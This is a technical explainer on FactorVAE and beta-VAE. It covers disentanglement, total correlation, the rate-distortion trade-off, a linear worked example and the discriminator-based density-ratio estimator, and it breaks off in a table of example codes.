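# FactorVAE and the Trade-off Between Disentanglement and Reconstruction

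## Latent factors, autoencoders and the goal of disentanglement

FactorVAE is a machine-learning method that turns each observation in a data set, usually an image, into a short list of numbers. It aims to make each number represent one property of what the image shows, such as an object's position or colour, and it learns without labels. Kim and Mnih (2018) of DeepMind introduced it in *Disentangling by Factorising*. The method builds on the variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress an observation and then rebuild it, and adds a penalty on statistical dependence between the numbers. Researchers call the properties factors of variation and the list of numbers a latent code, written $z$. A disentangled representation is a latent code that represents each factor in a separate dimension.

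### Two data sets with known factors

Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) made the *dSprites* data set as a "unit test" for disentanglement methods. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows one white shape on a black background. A program drew the images by varying five factors: the shape (square, ellipse or heart), its scale (6 values), its orientation (40 values), and its horizontal and vertical position (32 values each). Every combination occurs exactly once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. The makers also list colour as a sixth factor, but the shape is always white.

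Each dSprites image has 4,096 pixels, but five numbers determine it completely. An ideal code would have one dimension for each of these numbers, so that changing one dimension could rotate a heart without moving or resizing it. A code that replaced the two position coordinates with their sum and difference would have just as many dimensions and lose no information, since simple arithmetic recovers both coordinates. A network could reconstruct every image from it equally well, but changing either the sum or the difference alone would move the heart diagonally. A training objective that rewards only accurate reconstruction therefore does not favour the first code over the second.

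Even dSprites does not quite fit the ideal of one latent variable per factor. Orientation is circular, so a single number representing it has to jump at some point, such as from 359 degrees to 0, and the three shapes have no natural order.

Burgess and Kim (2018) built the *3D Shapes Dataset* in the same way but with richer images. It contains 480,000 colour images, also 64 by 64, of an object standing on a floor in front of a wall. Six factors generate the images: floor hue, wall hue and object hue (10 values each), object scale (8), object shape (4) and orientation (15). Again, every combination occurs once. The ideal code has six dimensions, and changing one might change the wall's colour without affecting the object's. Much of the quantitative evidence on disentanglement comes from artificial images because photographs of faces or chairs come with no such list of true factors.

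### The variational autoencoder

Both data sets fit a two-step model in which a few latent (unobserved) variables take random values, and an observation is then generated that depends on them. Researchers often assume that real data arise the same way, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, learns one mapping from code to observation and another from observation to code.

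Take one dSprites image $x$. The encoder, a neural network, reads its pixels and outputs two numbers for every dimension of the code, a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. Kim and Mnih gave their dSprites models ten dimensions, twice as many as there are factors, so their encoder outputs twenty numbers. Together these define the encoder posterior,

$$q(z|x)=\prod_{j=1}^{d}\mathcal{N}\big(z_j;\ \mu_j(x),\ \sigma_j^2(x)\big),$$

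which is a separate bell curve for each of the $d$ dimensions. For a given image the dimensions are independent of one another; this is what a Gaussian "with diagonal covariance" means. The encoder thus assigns the image a small cloud of possible codes instead of a point, and $\sigma_j$ is the width of the cloud along dimension $j$.

Next the model samples a code from the cloud by drawing a noise value $\epsilon_j$ from a standard normal distribution and computing $z_j=\mu_j+\sigma_j\epsilon_j$. Kingma and Welling wrote the sampling this way so that all the randomness is in $\epsilon$. The code then varies smoothly with $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the training algorithm can compute how a small change in the encoder's weights would have altered the result.

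The decoder is a second network that takes the sampled code and outputs the probability that each pixel is white. These probabilities define $p(x|z)$, the likelihood of the original image given the code. The model also includes a prior $p(z)$, the distribution assigned to codes before any image is given. In the standard VAE, the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension, and the dimensions are independent.

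Training should ideally maximise $\log p(x)$, the log-probability of the data under the model. Computing it would mean summing over every possible code, which is intractable when the decoder is a neural network. Kingma and Welling maximise a quantity that can never exceed it, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

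The first term is the expected reconstruction log-likelihood: sample codes from the image's cloud, decode them, and average how probable the original image is under the result. Its negative is the reconstruction error. The second term subtracts a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\left[\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right].$$

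The divergence is the average log ratio of a value's probability under $q$ to its probability under $p$, for values drawn from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping $q$ and $p$ generally changes its value. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

The KL term for a VAE's Gaussians has a closed form, in which dimension $j$ contributes $\tfrac12(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2)$. If the encoder gives $\mu_j=0$ and $\sigma_j=1$ for every image, this contribution is zero, but the dimension carries no information because all images have the same Gaussian. This is called posterior collapse. If the encoder gives one image $\mu_j=2$ and $\sigma_j=0.1$, the dimension contributes about 3.8 nats for that image. Accurate reconstruction calls for narrow Gaussians that lie well apart, and both properties increase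 the KL term. In *β-VAE*, the model Kim and Mnih compare with their own, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) multiply the KL term by a weight β greater than 1.

### The codes of a whole data set

The ELBO treats images one at a time, whereas disentanglement depends on how the codes of all the images lie relative to one another. The aggregate posterior describes this. It is the average of the encoder posteriors over the $N$ images,

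$$q(z)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}q(z|x^{(i)}),$$

and to draw from it one picks an image at random, encodes it and samples from its cloud. For dSprites it is a mixture of 737,280 Gaussians.

Each of those Gaussians has independent dimensions by construction, but their mixture may not. For example, with only two images and a two-dimensional code, the encoder might map one image to a narrow Gaussian centred at (−1, −1) and the other to one centred at (1, 1). The two coordinates are independent within each Gaussian, but over the whole data set the first coordinate predicts whether the second is near −1 or 1.

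Total correlation (TC) measures this kind of dependence. It is the KL divergence from the aggregate posterior to the product of its marginals, where a marginal $q(z_j)$ is the distribution of one dimension taken alone:

$$\mathrm{TC}=\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_{j=1}^{d}q(z_j)\Big).$$

The product is the distribution we would get if each dimension kept its own distribution but all the dimensions were independent. TC is zero exactly when the dimensions are already independent. For the two clouds above, it is about 0.69 nats, or one bit. TC also applies to more than two variables. *Total Correlation*, a documentation page for the information-theory software library dit, gives a worked example in which two identical copies of a fair coin flip have a TC of 1 bit, three copies have 2 bits, and four copies have 3.

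Mutual information, $I(x;z)$, measures how much information the code contains about the image. It is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,q(z))$ over all images, and it grows as the distribution of codes for each image becomes easier to distinguish from the distribution for the whole dataset. Its maximum on dSprites is the logarithm of 737,280, about 13.5 nats, which is the information needed to identify one image among all of them. Because the factors are independent, this total is the sum of roughly 3.5 nats for each position coordinate, 3.7 for orientation, 1.8 for scale and 1.1 for shape. A code that contains only 10 nats therefore leaves some uncertainty about the image.

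Low total correlation (TC) alone doesn't show that a model has learned a disentangled code. If the encoder outputs the prior for every input, the code's dimensions are independent but contain no information about the input. Kim and Mnih give this as their reason for always reading TC together with reconstruction error.

### What disentanglement means, and why anyone wanted it

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that disentanglement has no generally accepted formal definition. Kim and Mnih use a working definition in which a change in one dimension of the code corresponds to a change in one factor of variation, and that dimension is relatively insensitive to changes in the other factors. Higgins and colleagues use nearly the same words. Both papers credit the definition to Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), whose survey *Representation Learning* distinguished disentanglement from the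 older goal of invariance. An invariant feature is insensitive to whatever is irrelevant to a task, which is fine if the task is known. Because the task is often unknown, or the same features must serve several tasks, Bengio and colleagues recommend separating as many factors as possible while "discarding as little information about the data as is practical". By that standard, a method that separates the factors but discards detail meets only part of the goal.

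Definitions of disentanglement differ in which codes they accept. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) has a looser definition than Kim and Mnih's, requiring only that a simple transformation of the code, ideally one that uses only a few of its elements, predict each factor. The sum-and-difference code for dSprites meets this definition because each coordinate is a linear function of two elements, but it fails Kim and Mnih's. Locatello and colleagues start from the factors instead, and require that a change in one factor should change one dimension. A code that stored the horizontal position twice would fail this requirement, even though it would satisfy Kim and Mnih's definition.

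Higgins and colleagues illustrate the expected benefit with an apple. A simulator that picks shape, colour and size independently can produce a small green apple as easily as a small red one or a big green one. If the code keeps shape in its own dimension, even a very simple classifier that uses shape will work as well on apples of another colour or size. They hoped that such codes would transfer between tasks and support reasoning about combinations missing from the training data. These were expectations more than findings, and Locatello and colleagues, who trained over 14,000 models, could not confirm that disentangled codes let later tasks learn from fewer examples.

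Labels would make the problem far easier, and methods that used them were already doing well by 2018. Kim and Mnih give three reasons for not using them: people learn factors of variation without being told what they are, labelling takes human time, and human labels may be inconsistent or miss factors that people find hard to identify. The last reason is the most specific to disentanglement, because a model trained on a fixed list of labelled factors is not trained to separate any others.

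Kim and Mnih assume that a fixed number of independently varying factors generate the data. If they do, and if each dimension of the code follows one factor, then the dimensions must also be independent, so the TC of the code should be close to zero. FactorVAE therefore penalizes TC to encourage disentanglement, but a low TC does not guarantee it. Higgins and colleagues observe that classical techniques such as principal component analysis also yield independent dimensions, which in general do not line up with the factors that generated the data.

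The factors in dSprites and 3D Shapes are independent because the datasets' makers included every combination of factor values once. Kim and Mnih acknowledge that their definition of disentanglement is simplistic, since it doesn't allow correlated factors or hierarchies among them, and that it suits synthetic data better than most realistic data. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, point out that hair length and gender are distinct concepts but statistically dependent. They propose defining factors by their separate effects on the observation, whether or not the factors occur independently.

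### Looking at latent traversals

To find out what a dimension encodes, researchers usually perform a latent traversal. They encode an image, move one dimension of the code through a range of values while holding the others fixed, and decode at each step. Higgins and colleagues sweep from −3 to 3, which covers nearly all of the standard normal prior. Each dimension produces a strip of images. The model has separated horizontal position from scale if the heart moves sideways along one strip and grows along another, but not if it does both in the same strip. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) reports that such strips appear in many papers on the subject. It also describes a rarer interactive form, in which users adjust the dimensions themselves and see the image change.

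Traversals are good at exposing failure but less suited to ranking methods. A strip shows one dimension of one trained model, starting from one image, and the same dimension may behave differently from another starting point. Training also begins from random weights, so the same method gives different codes on different runs. With a ten-dimensional code, ten runs and ten starting images, a fair inspection takes 1,000 strips for a single setting of the method, and someone has to judge each by eye. Kim and Mnih call this too slow and too subjective for reliable comparison. Their own results on 3D Shapes show that traversals from the best runs can mislead. Those from β-VAE and FactorVAE both separated all the factors, but over many runs both methods had trouble disentangling shape and scale. Where the true factors are unknown, as with photographs of faces, Kim and Mnih still had to rely on traversals.

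Two questions have driven work on FactorVAE and related models: how much disentanglement reduces reconstruction accuracy, and whether unlabelled data can determine the underlying factors. Higgins and colleagues warned in 2017 that a high β could blur the reconstructed images, and Kim and Mnih designed their penalty to reduce this loss of accuracy. Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data cannot determine the factors unless the model and the data meet further assumptions. Simon and colleagues have proved that such assumptions can suffice even when the factors are dependent. The main assumptions are that each factor changes the observation in a direction perpendicular to those of the other factors and that every combination of factor values can occur.

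## Why stronger regularisation in beta-VAE costs reconstruction

Higgins and colleagues derived β-VAE from a constrained problem. They wanted the most accurate reconstruction possible while the KL divergence from the encoder posterior to the prior stayed below some limit $\varepsilon$. The usual way to handle such a constraint is to move it into the objective with a multiplier, here β, that sets a price on each nat of divergence. For a fixed β the limit itself contributes only a constant, so it drops out and leaves

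$$\mathcal{L}_\beta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x^{(i)})}\big[\log p(x^{(i)}|z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x^{(i)})\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big].$$

Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary ELBO. Raising β above 1 gives a looser lower bound on the log-probability of the data. Higgins and colleagues expected a larger β to help disentanglement because the prior's dimensions are independent, so keeping the codes close to the prior should make their dimensions more independent. Decomposing the KL term shows why a larger β also blurs the images.

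### What the KL term contains

Averaged over the data set, the KL term is an expectation over pairs $(x,z)$, where $x$ is an image drawn at random and $z$ is a code sampled from its encoder posterior. Multiplying and dividing by the aggregate posterior $q(z)$ inside the logarithm separates it into two parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big]
&=\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left[\log\frac{q(z|x)}{p(z)}\right]\\
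&=\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left[\log\frac{q(z|x)}{q(z)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left[\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right]\\
&=I(x;z)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The average of $\log q(z|x)/q(z)$ is by definition the mutual information. The other average involves only $z$, so it reduces to a KL divergence between the aggregate posterior and the prior. Hoffman and Johnson published this split in *ELBO surgery* (2016), and Makhzani and Frey used it in *PixelGAN Autoencoders* (2017) to study how a code and a decoder divide the information in an image.

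Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, went one step further. The same trick, this time with the product of the marginals $q(z_j)$ and with $z$ drawn from $q(z)$, gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)
&=\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\log q(z)-\sum_j\log q(z_j)\Big]+\sum_j\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\log q(z_j)-\log p(z_j)\Big]\\
&=\mathrm{TC}+\sum_j\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).
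\end{aligned}$$

This step requires the prior's dimensions to be independent, as they are in the standard normal. The final sum, the dimension-wise KL, measures how far each dimension's own distribution is from the standard normal. It doesn't measure dependence between dimensions, so two perfectly correlated dimensions contribute nothing to it if each is standard normal.

Substituting both results into the objective gives

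$$\mathcal{L}_\beta=\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-\beta\,I(x;z)-\beta\,\mathrm{TC}-\beta\sum_j\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

Raising β to discourage dependence between the code's dimensions also raises the penalty on the information the code carries about the image. Makhzani and Frey point out that this penalty directly conflicts with reconstruction when the decoder is simple, meaning that it treats the pixels as independent once the code is given. Such a decoder gets all its information about a particular image from the code. A more powerful decoder that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it can avoid the conflict, but it may then not use the code at all. The β-VAE and FactorVAE experiments used simple decoders.

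Hoffman and Johnson measured the two parts for ordinary VAEs (β = 1) trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits:

| Code dimensions | Average KL (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | KL from aggregate posterior to prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

The information cannot exceed log 60,000, about 11.0 nats, so with ten or more dimensions nearly every image had its own region of the code space. With ten dimensions, the part of the KL term that includes total correlation was 8.35 nats, less than half of the whole term. Hoffman and Johnson did not divide this part further, so the share due to dependence alone is unknown.

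### A linear example

A small model with an exact solution shows how the information penalty acts. Suppose the data are three-dimensional and Gaussian, with variances $v$ = 4, 1 and 0.25 along three perpendicular directions, the principal axes. The decoder is linear and adds Gaussian noise of fixed variance $s$ = 0.1 to its output $Wz$. Its reconstruction log-likelihood is then $-\|x-Wz\|^2/2s$ plus a constant. Dividing the whole β-VAE objective by β leaves the best encoder and decoder unchanged and gives

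$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_\beta}{\beta}=-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-Wz\|^2}{2\beta s}-\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big]+\text{constant}.$$

This is the objective of an ordinary VAE whose decoder noise has variance $\beta s$ instead of $s$. In effect, a larger β makes the model treat more of the data as noise. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2026) extends the equivalence to non-linear decoders with Gaussian noise and credits the original result to Lucas and colleagues (2019).

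An ordinary VAE with a linear decoder has the same optimum as probabilistic principal component analysis, a classical model with a closed-form solution. With noise $\beta s$ and one code dimension for each axis, the solution for an axis with $v>\beta s$ is

$$w=\sqrt{v-\beta s},\qquad \mu(x)=\frac{w}{v}\,x,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{\beta s}{v},$$

where $w$ is the decoder's weight, $x$ is the data's coordinate along the axis, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the encoder's mean and variance. If $v\le\beta s$, then $w=0$ and the dimension collapses to the prior.

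Three quantities follow from this solution:

- **Distribution of the code.** Over the whole data set, the variance of an active dimension is $w^2/v+\beta s/v=1$. The aggregate posterior is therefore exactly the standard normal prior, and both total correlation and dimension-wise KL are zero.
- **Information.** Knowing the image reduces the code's variance from 1 to $\beta s/v$, so the dimension carries $\tfrac12\log(v/\beta s)$ nats.
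- **Squared error.** Decoding a sampled code gives an expected error of $(\beta s)^2/v$ because the decoder shrinks its output towards the mean, plus $(v-\beta s)\beta s/v$ from the noise in the code. The two add up to $\beta s$. A collapsed axis has error $v$, so in general the error is $\min(v,\beta s)$.

| β | Squared error per axis | Total error | Information per axis (nats) | Total information (nats) | TC |
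|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.84, 1.15, 0.46 | 3.45 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.15, 0.46, 0 | 1.61 | 0 |
| 20 | 2, 1, 0.25 | 3.25 | 0.35, 0, 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

By β = 4, the model no longer encodes the axis with the smallest variance. At β = 20, it encodes only the axis with the largest variance, and decoding the mean code returns half of the true coordinate on that axis. From β = 40, the code carries no information about the input, so the decoder outputs the average of the data every time. Blurred images are a milder case of this averaging, because the decoder outputs an average for any detail the code doesn't determine.

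The error of $\beta s$ is the point where the benefit of encoding more information equals the penalty. On an axis with squared error $e$, a little more information lowers the error at a rate of $2e$ per nat, which improves the log-likelihood by $e/s$ per nat. The penalty is $\beta$ per nat. More information therefore improves the objective until the error has fallen to $\beta s$, and the optimal encoder stores no information about an axis whose variance is below that level.

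Total correlation is zero in every row, including β = 1, so raising β in this model removes information without making the code more independent. Chen and colleagues argue that β-VAE cannot reach low total correlation without also reaching low mutual information, because both have the same weight. This is too strong as a general claim, since the code at β = 1 is fully independent and still carries 3.45 nats. But β-VAE cannot penalise total correlation more heavily without also penalising mutual information more heavily. With images, unlike in this example, a larger β usually has some dependence to remove, because the aggregate posterior rarely matches the prior, as the MNIST figures show.

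The gradual loss in the table depends on holding the decoder noise fixed. Vu, Wan and Wei (2026) proved in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* that when a linear-Gaussian model also learns its noise, any β above 1 drives the information to zero.

The equivalence also means that a value of β has little meaning on its own. With Gaussian noise, β = 4 and $s$ = 0.1 give the same optimal encoder and decoder weights as β = 1 and $s$ = 0.4. Higgins and colleagues used β = 4 on dSprites, 5 on images of chairs, 20 on 3D faces and 250 on photographs of celebrities, but the four models cannot be ranked by regularisation strength from these values alone. They rescaled β by the ratio of code dimensions to pixels before comparing settings. Kim and Mnih's dSprites decoder outputs pixel probabilities and has no noise variance, so for that model the equivalence is only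 an analogy.

### Why disentanglement rises and then falls

Higgins and colleagues found that disentanglement followed an inverted U as β increased. Kim and Mnih explained this by splitting the KL term into $\mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$ and $I(x;z)$. As β first increases, the heavier penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$ pushes the dimensions towards independence, while the code still contains enough information to tell the factors apart. As β increases further, the penalty on $I(x;z)$ removes so much information that the code no longer determines the factors.

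Higgins and colleagues observed that a β-VAE with a high β tends to lose factors that change the image only slightly, just as the linear model drops its low-variance axes first. In dSprites, turning a small square alters far fewer pixels than moving it across the image. This fits the results of Kim and Mnih, whose best β-VAE on dSprites captured position and scale but struggled with orientation and shape. Higgins and colleagues add that a code with too little capacity for all the factors may also combine several of them in shared dimensions, an effect the linear model does not show.

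Vu and colleagues measured disentanglement at settings from β = 1 to 256, with ten runs per setting. They used dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D-real, a set of photographs of a robot arm holding objects. On all three, disentanglement peaked at an intermediate β and then declined, most sharply on the photographs. Their two disentanglement scores use the difference between how well the best and second-best dimensions predict each factor. This difference is zero when no dimension predicts anything, so an empty code and a thoroughly mixed one can both score near zero.

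Measurements of total correlation help distinguish these cases. Chen and colleagues averaged 40 runs at each β on dSprites and found that at high β the total correlation of β-VAE stopped falling while disentanglement kept getting worse. On 3D faces, β-VAE reached very low total correlation, which they suspect came from dimensions collapsing to the prior. The loss of information accounts for both results, and neither suggests that dependence between latent dimensions had returned.

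The explanation for the rising side of the curve is less certain. Chen and colleagues present the role of total correlation only as a hypothesis, and the linear model has no total correlation for β to reduce. Allen instead attributes the improvement to wider encoder posteriors. In that account, the encoder's diagonal covariance constrains how the decoder responds to each dimension, and a higher β applies this constraint over a larger region of the code space.

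Neither account predicts the best β in advance. Kim and Mnih reported β = 7 as the best setting on dSprites in a 2017 workshop version of their paper and β = 4 in the 2018 version. On 3D Shapes, the best average score came at β = 24. The training objective doesn't help choose β either, because Higgins and colleagues found that the sharpest reconstructions often came from entangled codes. They recommended using a disentanglement score to choose β if some labels are available, and inspecting latent traversals if not.

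### The trade-off as rate and distortion

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, describe the same trade-off in the language of data compression. The distortion $D$ is the reconstruction error, and the rate $R$ is the average KL term. With $H$ for the entropy of the data, they show that

$$H-D\le I(x;z)\le R.$$

Low distortion $D$ requires high information, which requires a high rate $R$. For a given family of networks, the lowest achievable distortion at each rate forms a curve. The ELBO is $-(D+R)$, while β-VAE minimises $D+\beta R$, which selects the point where the curve has slope $-\beta$. At that point, a small reduction in rate raises distortion by β times as much.

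In the linear example, the rate equals the information, and the distortion is the total squared error divided by $2s$, plus a constant. Raising β from 1 to 4 lowers the rate by 1.84 nats and adds 3.75 nats of distortion, or about two nats of distortion per nat of rate. Raising it from 4 to 20 lowers the rate by another 1.26 nats and adds 11 nats of distortion, or almost nine per nat. Reconstruction worsens more per nat at high β because the rate reductions that add the least distortion have already been made.

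The gap between the rate $R$ and $I(x;z)$ is $\mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$, the part of the KL term that contains total correlation. If a model could reduce this gap without changing the information in the code, its rate would fall with no need for higher distortion. Hoffman and Johnson found that their networks had difficulty matching the aggregate posterior $q(z)$ to the prior $p(z)$, even though nothing in principle prevented it. When a model cannot reduce the gap, a higher β can lower the rate only by making the model discard information.

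Alemi and colleagues also show that the ELBO can leave the amount of information in the code undetermined, because with sufficiently flexible networks, a decoder that ignores the code can have the same ELBO as one that relies on it completely. They generated data from a hidden binary variable, with probabilities of about 70% and 30%, so that each observation carried 0.5 nats of information about the variable. A flexible VAE fitted the data almost perfectly with a rate of only 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model to reach a rate of 0.5 nats, its codes formed two clusters of roughly the right sizes. Changing β would not have fixed the rate, because many points on a straight stretch of the rate-distortion curve share the same slope.

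Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) also treat β as a limit on how much information the code can hold in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, which is also why they raise the permitted KL gradually during training. They think this limit helps make the code more factorised, whereas Kim and Mnih doubted that disentanglement requires penalising information more heavily than an ordinary VAE does. Kim and Mnih's counterexample was InfoGAN, an image generator trained to increase the information shared between part of its code and the image. This counterexample is weak, because a more stable version of InfoGAN did poorly on dSprites in their own experiments.

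Makhzani and Frey removed the information penalty entirely and found that they had to add noise to the encoder's input, which Kim and Mnih took as a sign that some limit on information is essential. FactorVAE therefore keeps the VAE's KL term at its normal weight and adds a penalty only on total correlation.

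## How FactorVAE estimates and penalises total correlation

To train FactorVAE, Kim and Mnih maximise

$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{ELBO}(x^{(i)})-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,\bar q(z)\big),$$

where $\bar q(z)=\prod_j q(z_j)$ is the product of the marginals and the weight γ on total correlation is zero or positive. The ELBO already contains total correlation once, inside its KL term. Splitting that term as in the analysis of β-VAE gives

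$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma=\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-I(x;z)-(1+\gamma)\,\mathrm{TC}-\sum_j\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

A β-VAE with β = 4 penalises both the information in the code and its total correlation with a weight of 4. FactorVAE with γ = 35, the setting of Kim and Mnih's best-scoring run on dSprites, penalises information with a weight of 1 and total correlation with a weight of 36.

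The new objective is still a lower bound on the average log-probability of the data, because subtracting a penalty that is never negative cannot raise the ELBO. Kim and Mnih consider the bound useful because it ensures that the prior and decoder form a valid generative model for use in other tasks, such as planning.

*Disentangling by Factorising* also tests a simpler penalty, γ times the divergence from $q(z)$ to the prior $p(z)$, which also has independent dimensions and is trivial to sample from. This penalty gave somewhat lower disentanglement on dSprites. The paper's explanation is that it pulls the codes towards one arbitrarily chosen independent distribution, whereas total correlation is zero for any distribution with independent dimensions. The marginals of the trained FactorVAE models did look quite different from the standard normal.

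### Why the penalty has to be estimated

Total correlation is the average of $\log q(z)/\bar q(z)$ over codes drawn from $q(z)$. Drawing the codes takes little computation, but evaluating $q(z)$ at just one of them requires summing a Gaussian density for every image in the data set. For a batch of 64 codes on dSprites, that is 64 × 737,280, or about 47 million densities. The encoder changes at every training step, so the program would also have to re-encode the whole data set at each of Kim and Mnih's 300,000 steps.

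To save computation, Kim and Mnih tried averaging over the Gaussians of one batch instead, but even with batches of 10,000 images the estimates of total correlation were negative, which is impossible for a KL divergence. The encoder's Gaussians become narrow during training, so a code from an image outside the batch usually lands far from all of the batch's Gaussians. Suppose that every Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.1 and that the nearest one is 0.5 away in each of ten dimensions. The log-density of that Gaussian at the code is then 125 nats below its peak. The estimate of $\bar q(z)$ is much less affected, because it is computed separately for each dimension, and in any single dimension some Gaussian in the batch is probably close. The estimated ratio $q(z)/\bar q(z)$ is therefore far too small. Drawing the codes from the batch's own Gaussians avoids the negative values, but in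 Kim and Mnih's trials it gave about the same trade-off as β-VAE. Chen and colleagues later made a minibatch estimator work in β-TCVAE.

### One training step

FactorVAE avoids evaluating either density. It needs only samples from both distributions and a classifier, the discriminator, which takes a code and outputs the probability $D(z)$ that the code came from $q(z)$ and not from $\bar q(z)$. Each training step has four stages:

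1. The encoder reads a random batch of $m$ images, and the program samples one code per image. These are samples from $q(z)$, here called real codes.
2. The program computes the VAE objective on this batch, with $\frac1m\sum_i\log\frac{D(z^{(i)})}{1-D(z^{(i)})}$ in place of the total correlation, and updates the encoder and decoder.
3. The encoder reads a second random batch, and the program again samples one code per image. It then shuffles each dimension across the batch with a separate random permutation, so that a shuffled code may take its first number from image 12, its second from image 50 and so on. These codes stand in for samples from $\bar q(z)$.
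4. The program updates the discriminator to give high probabilities to the real codes from the first batch and low ones to the shuffled codes. The loss is the cross-entropy, $-\frac{1}{2m}\big[\sum\log D(z_{\text{real}})+\sum\log(1-D(z_{\text{shuffled}}))\big]$.

The four stages repeat until training ends. The discriminator never reaches its optimum for a given encoder, because the encoder has changed by the next step.

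Shuffling keeps each dimension's set of values, and so its marginal distribution, but breaks the dependence between dimensions. Kim and Mnih took the method from statistical tests of independence. In a finite batch, some dependence remains. With a batch of $m$ two-dimensional codes, each shuffled code has a $1/m$ chance of containing two values from the same image, so on average the shuffled codes follow $\frac1m q(z)+(1-\frac1m)\bar q(z)$. This makes the two distributions look slightly more alike than they are, so even a perfect discriminator would underestimate the total correlation by at least a fraction $1/m$, or 1.6% for $m=64$. With ten dimensions and a batch of 64, about half of the shuffled codes contain at least two values from the same image. Larger batches reduce this effect.

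### The density-ratio trick

To see why the classifier's output contains the ratio, consider what the cross-entropy rewards at one point $z$. With equal numbers of real and shuffled codes, the best value of $D(z)$ maximises

$$q(z)\log D(z)+\bar q(z)\log\big(1-D(z)\big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D(z)$ to zero gives $q(z)/D(z)=\bar q(z)/(1-D(z))$. The solution is

$$D^*(z)=\frac{q(z)}{q(z)+\bar q(z)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D^*(z)}{1-D^*(z)}=\frac{q(z)}{\bar q(z)}.$$

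The second derivative is negative everywhere, so this is a maximum. Averaging the log of the ratio over real codes gives the total correlation:

$$\mathrm{TC}=\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\left[\log\frac{D^*(z)}{1-D^*(z)}\right].$$

*Semantics Disentangling for Generalized Zero-Shot Learning* (2021) derives the same identity from Bayes' rule. $D^*(z)$ is the posterior probability of the label "real", and the odds of that label equal the density ratio when both labels are equally common in training. Otherwise, the odds need a correction for the imbalance.

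Kim and Mnih's discriminator outputs two logits, one for each label. Their difference is $\log \frac{D}{1-D}$, so the program never computes the ratio from $D$. The difference is zero when the discriminator assigns a code equal probability of being real or shuffled.

### An example with two correlated dimensions

Suppose that the aggregate posterior is Gaussian with two dimensions, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. For a Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives the total correlation in closed form as half the difference between the log of the product of the variances and the log of the determinant of $\Sigma$. Here that is $-\tfrac12\log(1-0.8^2)\approx0.51$ nats. The log ratio at any code is

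$$\log\frac{q(z)}{\bar q(z)}\approx0.511+2.222\,z_1z_2-0.889\,(z_1^2+z_2^2).$$

At (1, 1) the log density ratio is about 0.96, so the optimal discriminator outputs 0.72. At (1, −1) the ratio is about −3.49, and the output is 0.03. The two points are equally likely under $\bar q$, but a positive correlation makes the second very rare among real codes.

The next table shows a batch of six real codes with a sample correlation of 0.80. Only the second dimension is permuted, because with two dimensions that is enough to break the link between them.

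| Real code | Optimal $D$ | Log ratio | Shuffled code | Optimal $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.5, −1.3) | 0.79 | 1.34 | (−1.5, 0.4) | 0.05 |
| (−0.7, −0.9) | 0.68 | 0.76 | (−0.7, −1.3) | 0.64 |
| (−0.2, 0.7) | 0.43 | −0.27 | (−0.2, 1.2) | 0.21 |
| (0.3, −0.1) | 0.59 | 0.36 | (0.3, −0.9) | 0.29 |
| (0.8, 1.2) | 0.69 | 0.80 | (0.8, 0.7) | 0.68 |
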